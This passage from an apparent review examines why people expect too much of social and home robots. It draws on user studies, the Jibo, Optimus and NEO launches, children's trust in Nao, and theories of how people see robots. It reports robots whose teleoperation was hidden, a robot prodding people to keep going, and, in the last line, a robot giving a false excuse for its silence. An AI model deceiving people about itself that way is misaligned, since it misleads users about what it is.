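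These departures complicate the later rise in ratings. For example, ten households might rate a robot out of seven after two weeks, with three giving it 2, three giving it 4 and four giving it 6, an average of 4.2. If the three that gave it 2 and two of those that gave it 4 have stopped using it by the sixth month, and the other five repeat their ratings, the average rises to 5.6 even though no household likes the robot more. Statisticians can compare people who stay in a study with people who leave, but no method can recover what the leavers would have thought had they kept using the robot for six months.

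De Graaf and colleagues say the participants who remained at two months were more positive because those who rejected the robot had dropped out. The study's terms may have added to this, since participants who completed all the questionnaires and interviews could keep their robot, a reward that appeals mainly to people who like it.

The researchers blame the dropouts on a gap between what people expected and what they experienced. That is plausible, but human-likeness can hardly have caused the gap, since the robot was a rabbit and people compared it to a phone. Some people may have known exactly what the robot would do and still found, after a month, that looking at a phone was quicker, so disuse is a poor measure of the expectations gap.

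If anything, the seven who stayed had underestimated how they would feel about the robot. Most said that they would miss it, and most valued its company more than its usefulness. A 24-year-old woman compared it to a pet and called it part of the family. De Graaf's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Living with robots*, reports the same change more generally. Before they had a robot, people denied that they would ever form a relationship with one, but after living with it some admitted that they had. *The robot that stayed* (2025) examines how attachment and symbolic meaning helped a social robot last in the homes of families who kept it after its retirement. But only seven households remained in the Karotz study at six months, and they were the ones most likely to feel this way.

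### First expectations, two months later

An average that falls and rises does not show whether the person who was keenest at the start is still the keenest at the end. *Views from Within a Narrative* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of this in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a home where researchers test domestic robots. Twelve people visited about once a week for ten weeks. Before they met the robots, they filled in a questionnaire on how they would like to interact with them: as equals, as things to control, or as pets.

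In some sessions, participants acted out a morning or an afternoon at home. The main robot, Sunflower, had wheels, a touch screen, a tray and a simple moving head. It suggested breakfast and told them when the kettle had boiled or the doorbell rang. People who had wanted a robot that was their equal were much more likely to want such a robot for themselves, with correlations of 0.87 after the first morning session and 0.79 after the second, three weeks later. People who had wanted control liked the sessions less when the robot dog AIBO joined in a game that they could steer only indirectly. Most participants thought the robots suited other people better. They rated the robots' suitability for themselves at 2.2 to 2.5 out of 5, and for someone else, such as an elderly or disabled person, at 3.9 to 4.8.

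In other sessions the participants had to move 100 plastic balls from the kitchen to the living room using one hand, either alone or with Sunflower's tray. They then rated how hard the work had been. Over the weeks, some participants worked out that the fastest way was to let the robot travel back and forth by itself and load it whenever it was near. Syrdal correlated what people had wanted at the start with how much the robot lightened the work.

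| Correlation | Week 2 | Week 5 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting an equal, with relief from physical work | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Wanting control, with relief from time pressure | 0.03 | −0.58 | −0.69 |

One interpretation is that people who saw the robot as a partner left it to do its share, while people who wanted to control it spent their time giving it instructions. The preferences people stated before they first met the robot mattered more as they gained practice.

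The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Syrdal, who calls the analysis exploratory, calculated 108 such correlations for two tasks, and three passed the usual test of significance, when about five would be expected to pass by chance alone. The evidence from ratings of the acted-out mornings and afternoons is stronger, because 13 of those 48 correlations passed. In a second study, nine people came twice a week for sessions that followed a story in which the robot broke down, went away for repair and came back. Early preferences again predicted how people rated the robots throughout.

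The questionnaire asked what people wanted from the robots, which Horstmann and Krämer complain is easily confused with what people expect of them. Someone who wants a companion and gets a friendly machine may be pleased. Still, the result fits Rosén and colleagues' experiment with Pepper, in which people's expectations did not move closer together after two conversations.

### Jibo

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began selling the robot Jibo on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo in July 2014. Unlike the Karotz households, who got their robots for free, Jibo's first customers paid for theirs, years before receiving them. Jibo was under 30 centimetres tall, with no arms, legs or human face. Its rounded body swivelled, and a round screen on top usually showed a single glowing eye.

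Jibo's promotional video implied far more ability than its body did. In the video, a family used Jibo throughout the day to take photographs at a party, tell a child a story, pass on messages, order a takeaway and let a distant relative join in by video. The price was about $500 and delivery was due by the end of 2015. Backers put in more than $3 million and investors about $70 million.

The first Jibo robots reached homes in the autumn of 2017, at $899 for new buyers. By then the company had cancelled orders from outside North America. Jibo turned to face whoever was speaking, recognised faces, danced, joked and took pictures. *Time* magazine named it one of the best inventions of the year. But several features shown in the video, such as video calls, were missing, and reviewers pointed out that a smart speaker did more for much less money. Amazon had launched its Echo speaker four months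 after Jibo's campaign began, so people's expectations had changed while they waited. The company sold its assets in 2018, and in March 2019 the robots told their owners that their servers would soon shut down. Jeffrey Van Camp wrote in *Wired* that losing his Jibo was breaking his heart.

None of the companies behind the home robots Jibo, Kuri and Vector said that customers had expected too much. Jibo's makers had attributed their delays to the work the software still needed. Two rivals closed at about the same time and gave commercial reasons. Bosch, which owned the maker of Kuri, a small wheeled robot, said it had found no place for the product in its business. Anki, which made the palm-sized Vector, said a late investment deal had fallen through.

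A robot can create a large expectations gap without looking human, as Jibo did through its advertising. The gap's effect on sales cannot be separated from the effects of Jibo's price, its delay and competition from the Echo. Even if Jibo had arrived on time and done everything shown in its video, it might still have lost to a cheaper speaker.

### Optimus at a party

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, several of the company's Optimus humanoids walked among the guests, served drinks, danced, played hand games and chatted. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the audience that the robot would be able to walk the dog, mow the lawn and look after children, and that it might cost $20,000 to $30,000.

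Musk did not explain from the stage how much of this the robots were doing by themselves. Some guests asked, and in a video one of them posted, an Optimus replies that a human is assisting it. Within days, Adam Jonas, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, wrote that the robots had relied on remote operation, and Bloomberg reported that they used AI to walk while Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of their conversations and gestures. Nobody outside the company could test the machines.

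Remote operation leads people to credit a robot with its operator's abilities. A guest who watches an Optimus pour a drink under a person's control gets good evidence that its arms and hands can do the task, but none that its software can. Conversation misleads even more, because the guest is talking to a person with a sense of humour and a memory, and attributes both to the machine.

Psychologists who use a hidden operator in a Wizard of Oz study are supposed to tell participants afterwards, but nobody has that duty towards the millions who see a clip of a party. Those viewers also don't hear the answer given to one guest who asked. In December 2025, another widely shared clip, from a Tesla event in Miami, showed an Optimus lifting both hands to its head and then falling over backwards. Many viewers concluded that its operator had just taken off a headset, though the clip alone cannot prove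 that.

### NEO

The company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in late October 2025, and it has been far more open about its operators. NEO costs $20,000 to buy or about $500 a month to rent. It is about 1.7 metres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft body. It moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026).

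1X's website promised that "NEO works autonomously by default". For a chore the robot does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and guides it remotely. 1X uses the recordings to help train the software. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who buys the robot in 2026 has to accept this arrangement, because 1X cannot improve the product without data from people's homes.

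Before the launch, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tested an earlier model of NEO than the one 1X planned to sell. It did nothing autonomously, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Børnich still said that the version on sale would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped, with quality that would vary at first and improve quickly. Notebookcheck reports that, with a person in control, the robot took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator a few steps away, mainly because it struggled with the door, but that it did well with a vacuum cleaner.

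A person was already guiding NEO during those 67 seconds, so the delay must have come from the robot's body or its link to the operator, not from a failure to understand refrigerators. Software that controls the hands directly may be faster than a person in a headset, who cannot feel what the robot touches. But until someone measures this, it is too early for buyers to assume that autonomy will make NEO as quick as a person.

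Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, praised NEO's design and its skill under remote control, but saw a major gap between its abilities and what 1X was promising for 2026. He had yet to see any humanoid finish a whole household chore. Doing the laundry includes emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting away, but a typical demonstration shows only a few moments of it. The YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee criticised 1X for selling the robot before it could do what it was for. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a message to fellow AI researchers, agreed that this strategy often ends in disappointment, though he described remote operation as a stopgap until 1X has enough training data.

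In February 2026 Merritt wrote that the robot still needed help with chores. In April eWeek expected deliveries to begin that year (*1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, 2026), and OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gives the company's target as a first delivery to private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. A journalist's visit lasts only hours, so it may not reveal the kind of boredom that the Karotz households took up to two months to notice.

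Telling people that a robot has remote operators does not correct every false belief about what it can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that NEO can do three of ten chores alone and needs an operator for the other seven. A viewer who takes a video of all ten at face value expects the robot to do all ten alone, a gap of seven. A customer who has read that it works by itself "by default" knows about the operators but may take the phrase to mean eight chores out of ten, a gap of five. She will find out when she has to book an operator for a chore she expected the robot to do alone.

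She may also misjudge whether a person is watching, because the robot looks the same whether software or a stranger is controlling it. People who expect it to see no more than a household appliance does will walk past it in a towel. Børnich has said that an operator can connect only with the owner's approval, but this protects the owner's privacy better than that of a visiting friend who has never read the terms.

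### What a body promises

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In a 2024 essay, he argued that people judge from a robot's appearance what it can do and how intelligent it is, and that they will not accept a robot that fails to meet or slightly exceed those expectations. People expect a small disc on the floor to clean the floor, but not to wipe the windows. They expect a machine with a head, two arms and five-fingered hands to do roughly what a person can do, which is a much harder standard to meet.

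Ratings of robot pictures support Brooks's claim that people form expectations of a robot from its body, especially about physical work. The evidence is weaker for his claim that people reject robots that fall short of those expectations. Experiments moderately support the idea that such robots disappoint people, but commercial failures have too many other causes to show whether disappointment leads to rejection. Jibo fits Brooks's claim poorly, because its appearance suggested few abilities and its advertising raised the expectations it failed to meet.

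Makers of humanoids reply that homes already fit the human body. Stairs, door handles, worktops and dishwashers suit someone of a certain height with two hands, so a robot of that shape can use them without changes to the house. Brett Adcock, the founder of the humanoid company Figure, argues that the alternative is a different machine for every task. A human shape also helps with training, because a person's movements, recorded on video or through remote operation, transfer most easily to a robot with a similar body.

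This reply defends the human shape as engineering but doesn't address Brooks's point about expectations. A humanoid could be the right design for a kitchen and still mislead people who see it for the first time. If the robot could soon do everything its body suggests, those expectations would be accurate, but Brooks doubts that will happen soon. In 2025 he argued that robots cannot learn dexterity from video, because human hands rely on thousands of touch sensors, and that successful "humanoids" will eventually have wheels and hands unlike ours. He also advised people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, since it can hurt someone when it falls. A soft 30-kilogram robot partly addresses that danger, but a visitor cannot tell from its human shape how it will fall.

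People's stated preferences suggest a compromise between the two positions. The University of Twente's *Dutch people not in favour of humanoid robots* reports that, in de Graaf's research, most Dutch people wanted a social robot to have some human traits but to remain clearly a machine. They most welcomed the robot as a butler. De Graaf warned that an overly human appearance raises unrealistic expectations. Jonell and colleagues describe a study in which older adults were open to robots for a wide range of household tasks, and preferred a robot's help to a person's for chores and reminders.

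Most respondents in both surveys had never used the robots they were asked about, so their answers are more wishes than forecasts. People who prefer a robot to a human helper are also assuming that no human is involved. Someone who chose a robot to avoid having a stranger in the house might reconsider if a stranger can operate it.

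## Telling children and adults what the robot cannot do

Telling people what a robot can't do seems the simplest way to close the expectations gap, and it costs far less than building a better robot. Caroline van Straten and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tried this approach in three experiments with a total of 588 children.

### Fourteen interruptions

Earlier attempts to inform children changed little. Sherry Turkle and colleagues explained to children how a robot worked and let them control it, but the children still felt that it was a companion. In a study by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children who had seen a robot being programmed later attributed feelings and free will to it. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to some children as a friend and to others as a machine. They expected the children in the "friend" group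 to look at the robot more, laugh more and say goodbye when they left. The two groups differed slightly in gaze, but not in speech, smiles, manners or beliefs about whether the robot could think or feel.

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, suspected that these studies had targeted the wrong belief. Children see no contradiction in a robot being built by people and having a mind. A child can therefore watch an engineer program a robot and still think it gets sad, unless someone tells her it can't.

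The researchers tested this with 144 children aged eight and nine from six Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, the small plastic humanoid. Nao asked for the child's name and favourite colour, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant in the room controlled it, and it said the same things to every child. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times.

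With half the children, chosen at random, the experimenter used these interruptions to explain that Nao lacked intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions, an identity of its own and any understanding of other people. After Nao asked about the child's favourite colour, she said that robots don't have favourite things. When Nao offered a choice between fries and pancakes, she suggested answering "pizza" and pointed out that Nao couldn't respond properly. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless. She spoke to the other children just as often and for as long, but about subjects such as fairy tales and football. A second assistant then interviewed each child.

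| Average answer, from 1 to 5 | Not told | Told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao can think for itself, choose, and be happy or angry | 3.53 | 1.60 | −1.93 |
| Nao is a kind of person and not like a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | −1.31 |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | −1.16 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | −0.85 |
| I can trust Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | −0.44 |
| Talking to Nao felt like talking to a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | −0.32 |
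| Nao is my friend | 3.89 | 3.75 | −0.14 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. The children's answers changed most on the subjects the experimenter had talked about, and least on how they had felt with Nao. Children who had heard 14 times that Nao was an unfeeling machine still mostly agreed that talking to it felt like talking to a person.

The large differences at the top of the table need some caution, because a child who has just heard an adult say that robots can't think knows the right answer to "Nao can think for itself". Van Straten and colleagues anticipated this and also asked the children to place Nao on a nine-point scale between pictures of people (1) and a laptop (9). The informed children averaged 6.00 and the others 5.03, so the information did change their general view of Nao, but they still placed it closer to the middle of the scale than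 to the laptop. Nao's arms, legs and face may have influenced their answers, because the question did not separate how it looks from what it can do.

The trust questions were about whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, not how reliably it performed a task. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the informed children may have believed less in Nao's goodwill, or may have felt that it had hidden from them what the experimenter revealed. Trust also varied more among these children, so some must have lost far more of it than average.

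With 72 children in each group, the true effect on closeness could be anything from a slight rise to a drop of almost 0.4 points, which would be about as large as the fall in trust. The study therefore doesn't establish that friendship with a robot is independent of what a child believes about it, though van Straten and colleagues lean towards that conclusion.

The experimenter's explanation was also not entirely true. She told the children that the computer inside Nao determined everything it did, while an assistant was operating it from a few steps away. In *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten's group let some of the 168 children in their experiment, aged seven to ten, know about the operator. They also varied whether Nao described itself. Children who knew about the operator thought Nao less autonomous and less human-like, but they felt as close to it and trusted it as much as the others.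 This suggests that telling people about remote operation can correct the belief that a robot acts on its own, at least in children. Tesla's guests and the viewers of its clips might also have benefited from being told.

*Transparent robots* (2023) reports the largest of the three experiments, with 276 children aged eight to ten. The robot itself told half the children that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. The researchers had deliberately avoided this in 2020, partly because a robot that talks about its own limits seems to know itself, which is one of the abilities they wanted to rule out. The children who heard this from the robot trusted it less and felt less close to it. Both effects were statistically associated with a weaker tendency to see the robot as human-like.

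The University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021) summarises van Straten's doctoral thesis, which concluded that children may see robots as potential friends even when they know the robots' limits. If so, adults could offer children the benefits of this friendship without deceiving them. The 2023 result makes this less certain. Honesty about a robot's limits may make children feel somewhat less close to it, though the children in the 2020 experiment remained fond of Nao after hearing a good deal about what it could not do.

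An honest explanation of a robot's limits would also be different now. The experimenter told children that Nao could only say what someone had put into its computer, and she used pizza to demonstrate this. A robot that speaks through a large language model would have been able to talk about pizza at length, and the children might have concluded that the adult was wrong about its feelings too. Van Straten and colleagues foresaw that technical progress might change which information about robots is accurate.

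### Children who expected a robot to inject insulin

Ligthart, Blanson Henkemans and colleagues (2017), in *Expectation Management in Child-Robot Interaction*, worked with children who had diabetes and might come to rely on a robot, whereas the Amsterdam children spent 12 minutes with one and had nothing practical to gain from it. The researchers were helping to develop a system in which a Nao robot teaches children about diabetes in hospital, and an on-screen version encourages them to keep a diary of meals, insulin and blood glucose at home.

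At a week-long camp for 21 children with diabetes, aged eight to eleven, researchers asked the children what they would like the Nao robot to do. Many wanted help with pricking their fingers and injecting insulin, although the robot's hands were visibly unsuited to these tasks. The children also expected it to detect their feelings easily and to talk about anything they liked.

The researchers therefore warned the next group, thirteen children who met Nao in hospital before using the diary at home for three weeks. They told the children that the robot couldn't come home with them, and that its on-screen version would respond to their diary entries but couldn't chat. Because of a server fault, none of the children saw the on-screen version in advance.

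In interviews afterwards, four of the 13 said they had expected something different. One had thought he could take the robot home, and another had looked for a box to type in to talk to it, although the researchers had ruled out both. The other two had hoped for better or more frequent conversation. These four were less motivated to use the diary, felt less connected to the character on the screen and found it less sociable than the other nine did. They also wrote less, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

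Ligthart and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not measure what the children expected beforehand, and they formed the groups from what the children said at the end. Some children may have got bored with the diary first and then complained that it wasn't what they had expected. Two of the four also said they weren't disappointed. The firmer finding is that two of the 13 children kept a belief that an adult had contradicted in a one-hour introduction.

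Ligthart and colleagues recommend telling users that a function they expect is missing and also showing them, much as the Amsterdam experimenter did with the pizza. They also planned a tutorial in which the robot would teach children how to talk to it, and imagined robots that notice when a user is surprised or confused and correct the misunderstanding immediately. They left testing these ideas to future work.

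### Remedies and what is wrong with them

Malle and colleagues reviewed the possible remedies more generally and found a weakness in each. One remedy is to wait for robots to become as capable as they look. Until then, people would keep misplacing their trust in robots, being disappointed and giving up on them, and it is unclear whether they would return after years of this. Progress can also create new gaps between expectation and ability, as language models have done.

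Teaching everybody some robotics, for example by having children program machines, would protect people against deceptive sales talk. But poorer people have less access to good education, so they would remain the easiest to mislead. Malle and colleagues also doubt that technical knowledge affects automatic responses, such as following a robot's gaze.

A more drastic idea is to show people the machinery, by exposing the plastic under the fur of the robot seal Paro, or by unscrewing a robot's head and handing it to them. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which children who had seen how mechanical a robot was treated it just as socially as children who had not. People already fond of the robot would find the demonstration cruel. Van Straten's distinction also suggests that seeing the inside of a robot's head doesn't reveal what the robot can do. For example, an owner could not learn from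 the circuit boards whether the robot will notice a child choking.

Truthful advertising would tell buyers directly what a robot can and cannot do, but companies have little incentive to be modest because they have to satisfy funders and journalists who want exciting robots. Many buyers don't read manuals, and even those who hear about the limits may not absorb them, because a robot's eyes, speech and movement strongly suggest a mind. Malle and colleagues questioned whether explicit information could ever correct a wrong mental model, but said that experiments could test this. The Amsterdam experiments are partly encouraging because they show that information can change what children say they believe. However, they relied on an experimenter interrupting the robot 14 times, which few owners will have at home.

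People can ignore a product's manual more easily than its name. Malle and colleagues contrast Tesla's "Autopilot" with driver-assistance systems that other companies named "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise". They cite a study in which people overestimated the abilities of Tesla's cars more than those of comparable cars.

The robot could also reveal its own limits, by failing visibly or by saying that it can't or mustn't do something. A robot can show where it is about to go, for instance by projecting its path onto the floor, but it has no equally simple way to show what it can do. Malle and colleagues point out that people rarely list their own abilities. They mention their job or how long they have lived somewhere, and the listener infers what they can do from background knowledge that a robot and its user usually don't share. Talk about limits can also interrupt the task or make people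 suspect that something is wrong, and viewers in the microwave-meal study found the robot's warnings tiresome. Such talk might seem more natural if people thought of the robot as a learner, since teachers and pupils often discuss what the pupil can't do yet.

A robot may also seem cleverer if it explains itself well. Malle and colleagues worry that people would infer self-awareness from detailed explanations, and a caring nature from explanations tailored to them. The 2023 Amsterdam experiment is evidence against this, at least for short statements to children, who found the robot less human-like after it described its limits. A language model that can discuss its shortcomings at length, with apparent modesty, would be a harder test.

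Malle and colleagues prefer a robot whose looks, behaviour and advertising create lower expectations from the start. Its designers would add abilities in small steps and test each one with users. The Roomba vacuum cleaner developed in roughly this way. When its makers replaced coded beeps with spoken error messages, or random wandering with simple maps, owners had to change only a small part of their idea of the machine. Pepper, by contrast, arrived with a face, arms, a voice and supposed emotions all at once. Under the same policy, its makers would have started with a plainer robot that could follow a person's gaze, and added a human-like body only once that ability helped it to recognise people and take turns.

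People's expectations can jump even when a machine's abilities improve gradually. Cars have taken over driving in small steps, but a person is either driving or being driven. Once the car does most of the driving, people start to behave like passengers, reading or napping, and may not be able to take over in time when they need to. A home robot that handles nine chores out of ten could likewise leave someone who has stopped watching it unable to step in quickly enough. Malle and colleagues concede that designers don't yet know enough about which features raise which expectations.

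### Whether an informed person can consent

Berzuk and colleagues argue that even if a company did everything possible to inform its customers, this might not be enough for informed consent, the standard that doctors and researchers have to meet before they treat or study someone. Informed consent requires a person to understand the information as well as receive it. For example, a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ has not understood what she agreed to.

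Berzuk and colleagues divide the problem into congruence and autonomy. A robot is congruent if its appearance matches its abilities, and a user's view of the robot is congruent if it matches the facts. In their account, social robots can't be fully congruent because they work by prompting people to respond as they would to a living being. Autonomy is the freedom to act on what one knows. A user may know that the robot's smile is only a display and still find it hard to refuse the robot's requests.

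In one experiment, people did a tedious task that they knew they could stop at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot prodded them to go on, and nearly half obeyed. Some explained that they didn't think the robot could respond to anything unexpected. Their low opinion of its abilities, though perhaps correct, made them more compliant. A warning that the robot was inflexible would hardly have helped them.

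The philosopher John Danaher has argued that a robot that hides an ability is worse than one that pretends to have an ability it lacks. If a robot's eyes are only painted on, someone who thinks it can see will just be more careful than necessary, but a robot that pretends to stop watching betrays a person who has relaxed. Berzuk and colleagues reply that a pretended ability can also do harm, because people who overestimate a robot may trust it too much. The evacuation experiments support them, since the researchers did not find that participants in the smoke were too cautious.

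Berzuk and colleagues don't oppose all social robots, but they want designers to be as open as possible about the pretence and to limit it to matters that have little bearing on whether someone would agree to use the robot. On this advice, a receptionist robot could have eyebrows, but it shouldn't appear to close its eyes. The law already places some responsibility on businesses that profit when people lower their guard. In Canada, for example, a business that serves alcohol has some duty to keep its customers safe, and Berzuk and colleagues think robot makers may have a similar duty.

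Their argument rests on legal principles and other people's experiments. They acknowledge that researchers staged many of those experiments to produce an exaggerated effect. The argument could also rule out consent that everyone accepts. People who buy a ticket for a sad film know that it will make them cry, and they cry anyway, but nobody thinks their consent is invalid. An involuntary response to a robot is a problem for consent if it leads people to do something they would otherwise refuse, such as buying what the robot recommends or telling it a secret that its owner can hear.

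### Automatic responses and puppets

People who know that a robot has no feelings often still treat it as if it did. Malle and colleagues think this is because some social responses are automatic, perhaps partly because of evolution, and can differ from what a person believes. They cite an experiment by Xuan Zhao and others in which participants considered how things looked from a very human-like robot's position, even after being told that the robot was a wax figure.

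Clark and Fischer's *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022) proposes that people treat a robot much as they treat a puppet or a stage actor. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can see a block of marble, see that it depicts a man, and think of David preparing to fight Goliath, all at once. In the same way, a person with a toy dinosaur robot sees plastic and motors, understands that they depict a dinosaur, and plays with the dinosaur. She can stroke it when it stretches its neck, and turn it over to check the batteries when it suddenly freezes, without holding a false belief at either moment.

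According to Stanford University's *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*, Clark and Fischer also argue that when a robot gives bad information or injures someone, people blame its owner or operator, just as they would blame the puppeteer if a puppet insulted them. Fischer considers their theory more respectful of users than rival theories, because it doesn't require assuming that anyone who talks to a robot is lonely, irrational or confused.

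The journal published the article with responses from dozens of researchers. Byron Reeves, who co-wrote *The Media Equation*, accepted that people sometimes treat robots as depictions, but thought the theory described a process too slow to explain their first reactions. A cinemagoer jumps when a dinosaur appears and only then remembers that it isn't real. He thought "interpretation" and "imagination" were the wrong words for something that takes milliseconds.

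In their reply, *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) compare a robot's user to the reader of a novel, who doesn't have to enter the story afresh with every sentence. Once immersed, people need no extra time or effort for each response. Clark adds that his granddaughter treated dolls as characters before she was two, so understanding a depiction can't require much reflection.

This answers the objection about slowness better than the one about the cinemagoer. A reader already immersed in a novel can respond quickly, but the Media Equation and the automatic account are also meant to explain how people react to a robot they have only just noticed.

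Other critics argued that a special mental process for depictions is unnecessary. People respond socially to many things that don't depict anyone, so a more general tendency to see minds and intentions could explain robots as well. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which people attributed intentions and emotions to moving abstract shapes, and even to a moving stick. The stick is hard for Clark and Fischer to explain unless they say that people invent the character themselves, which would be hard to distinguish from anthropomorphism. Others thought that people see robots as a separate kind of being, neither machine nor character. The Amsterdam children's answers, near the middle between human and machine, would fit that view, but they would also fit a child who thinks of both.

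Malle and Zhao (2023) pointed out that Clark and Fischer make two claims, one about what robots are and one about what people take them for. This matters for the expectations gap because either claim can be true without the other. People will expect too much of a robot if it is only a depiction and they take it for a real agent, and too little if robots become agents that decide things for themselves and people still treat them as puppets.

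### Telling the two explanations apart

Many of the observations each side relies on fit both explanations. A wax figure itself depicts a person, so participants who took its visual perspective may have been doing what visitors to a wax museum do. The owner who strokes the dinosaur and then checks its batteries may be switching between treating it as a character and as a machine, or she may have reacted automatically and then corrected herself.

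Asking people how they see a robot won't settle the question either. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may not be able to observe how they are interpreting a robot, so their reports may be incomplete or wrong. Someone who says "I was only playing along" may be right, or she may have found an acceptable explanation for a reaction she didn't choose.

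A better test would make people lose money by responding socially to the robot. Suppose participants have to press a key as soon as a light appears on the left or the right, and earn more for being quick. Just before the light appears, a robot turns its head towards one side at random, and the participants know that the direction means nothing. If they are slower when the robot looks to the wrong side, they are following its gaze even though it loses them money. That would support the view that the response is automatic, since people can normally stop pretending when it costs them money. Clark and Fischer could answer that immersion isn't fully under people's control, since people cry at films without choosing to. But the more involuntary they take immersion to be, the less their prediction differs from Malle's.

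The timing of information might also help. Malle and colleagues suggest comparing people who learn a robot's true abilities before they meet it with people who learn them afterwards. In research on persuasion, a warning beforehand works when the persuasion appeals to explicit reasoning. By analogy, responses to a robot that persist despite a warning probably depend less on conscious thought than those the warning prevents. The Amsterdam experimenter gave the information during the encounter, so her results don't show whether giving it before or after works better.

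The 2020 and 2023 Amsterdam results weakly support Clark and Fischer's theory that people treat social robots as depictions of characters. When an adult explained from outside the game that Nao had no feelings, the children still felt about as close to it. When the robot said something similar itself, they felt less close. The theory would explain this because an adult talking about a puppet leaves its character unchanged, while a puppet that says it has no feelings becomes a colder character. But the difference could also come from the larger sample in 2023, which could detect a smaller effect.

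Although the two explanations conflict, both imply that politeness towards a robot is weak evidence of high expectations. What people rely on the robot to do when a mistake would matter is better evidence. A theatre audience doesn't call the police when a character is stabbed, but parents who leave a small child alone with a robot tutor are no longer treating it as theatre, whatever they say about it.

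Clark and Fischer don't deny that people overestimate social robots, and Fischer gives the example of a robot maths tutor that won't notice a child climbing over a balcony. People can't tell from a depiction which of the character's abilities the machine really has. They have to learn this, as an actor has to learn which doors on a stage set open and which are only painted on. A tutor in a story would notice the child, and parents may assume the robot would too, without believing that it is a person.

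The explanations differ most in the remedies they imply. If people understand that the robot is a depiction, it should help to tell them which of its apparent abilities are real, and Clark wants designers to make their robots' limits clearer. If the responses are automatic, people will learn the robot's limits, describe them correctly in an interview and still lower their voices when it seems to be listening. Designers would then have to remove the misleading signal, for example by leaving the eyes off a robot that can't see.

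Language models make it harder to follow the advice to tell people what a robot cannot do. The Stockholm robot gave a false excuse for its silence that sounded like a fact about the machine, whereas people take a puppet's remarks as part of the story.
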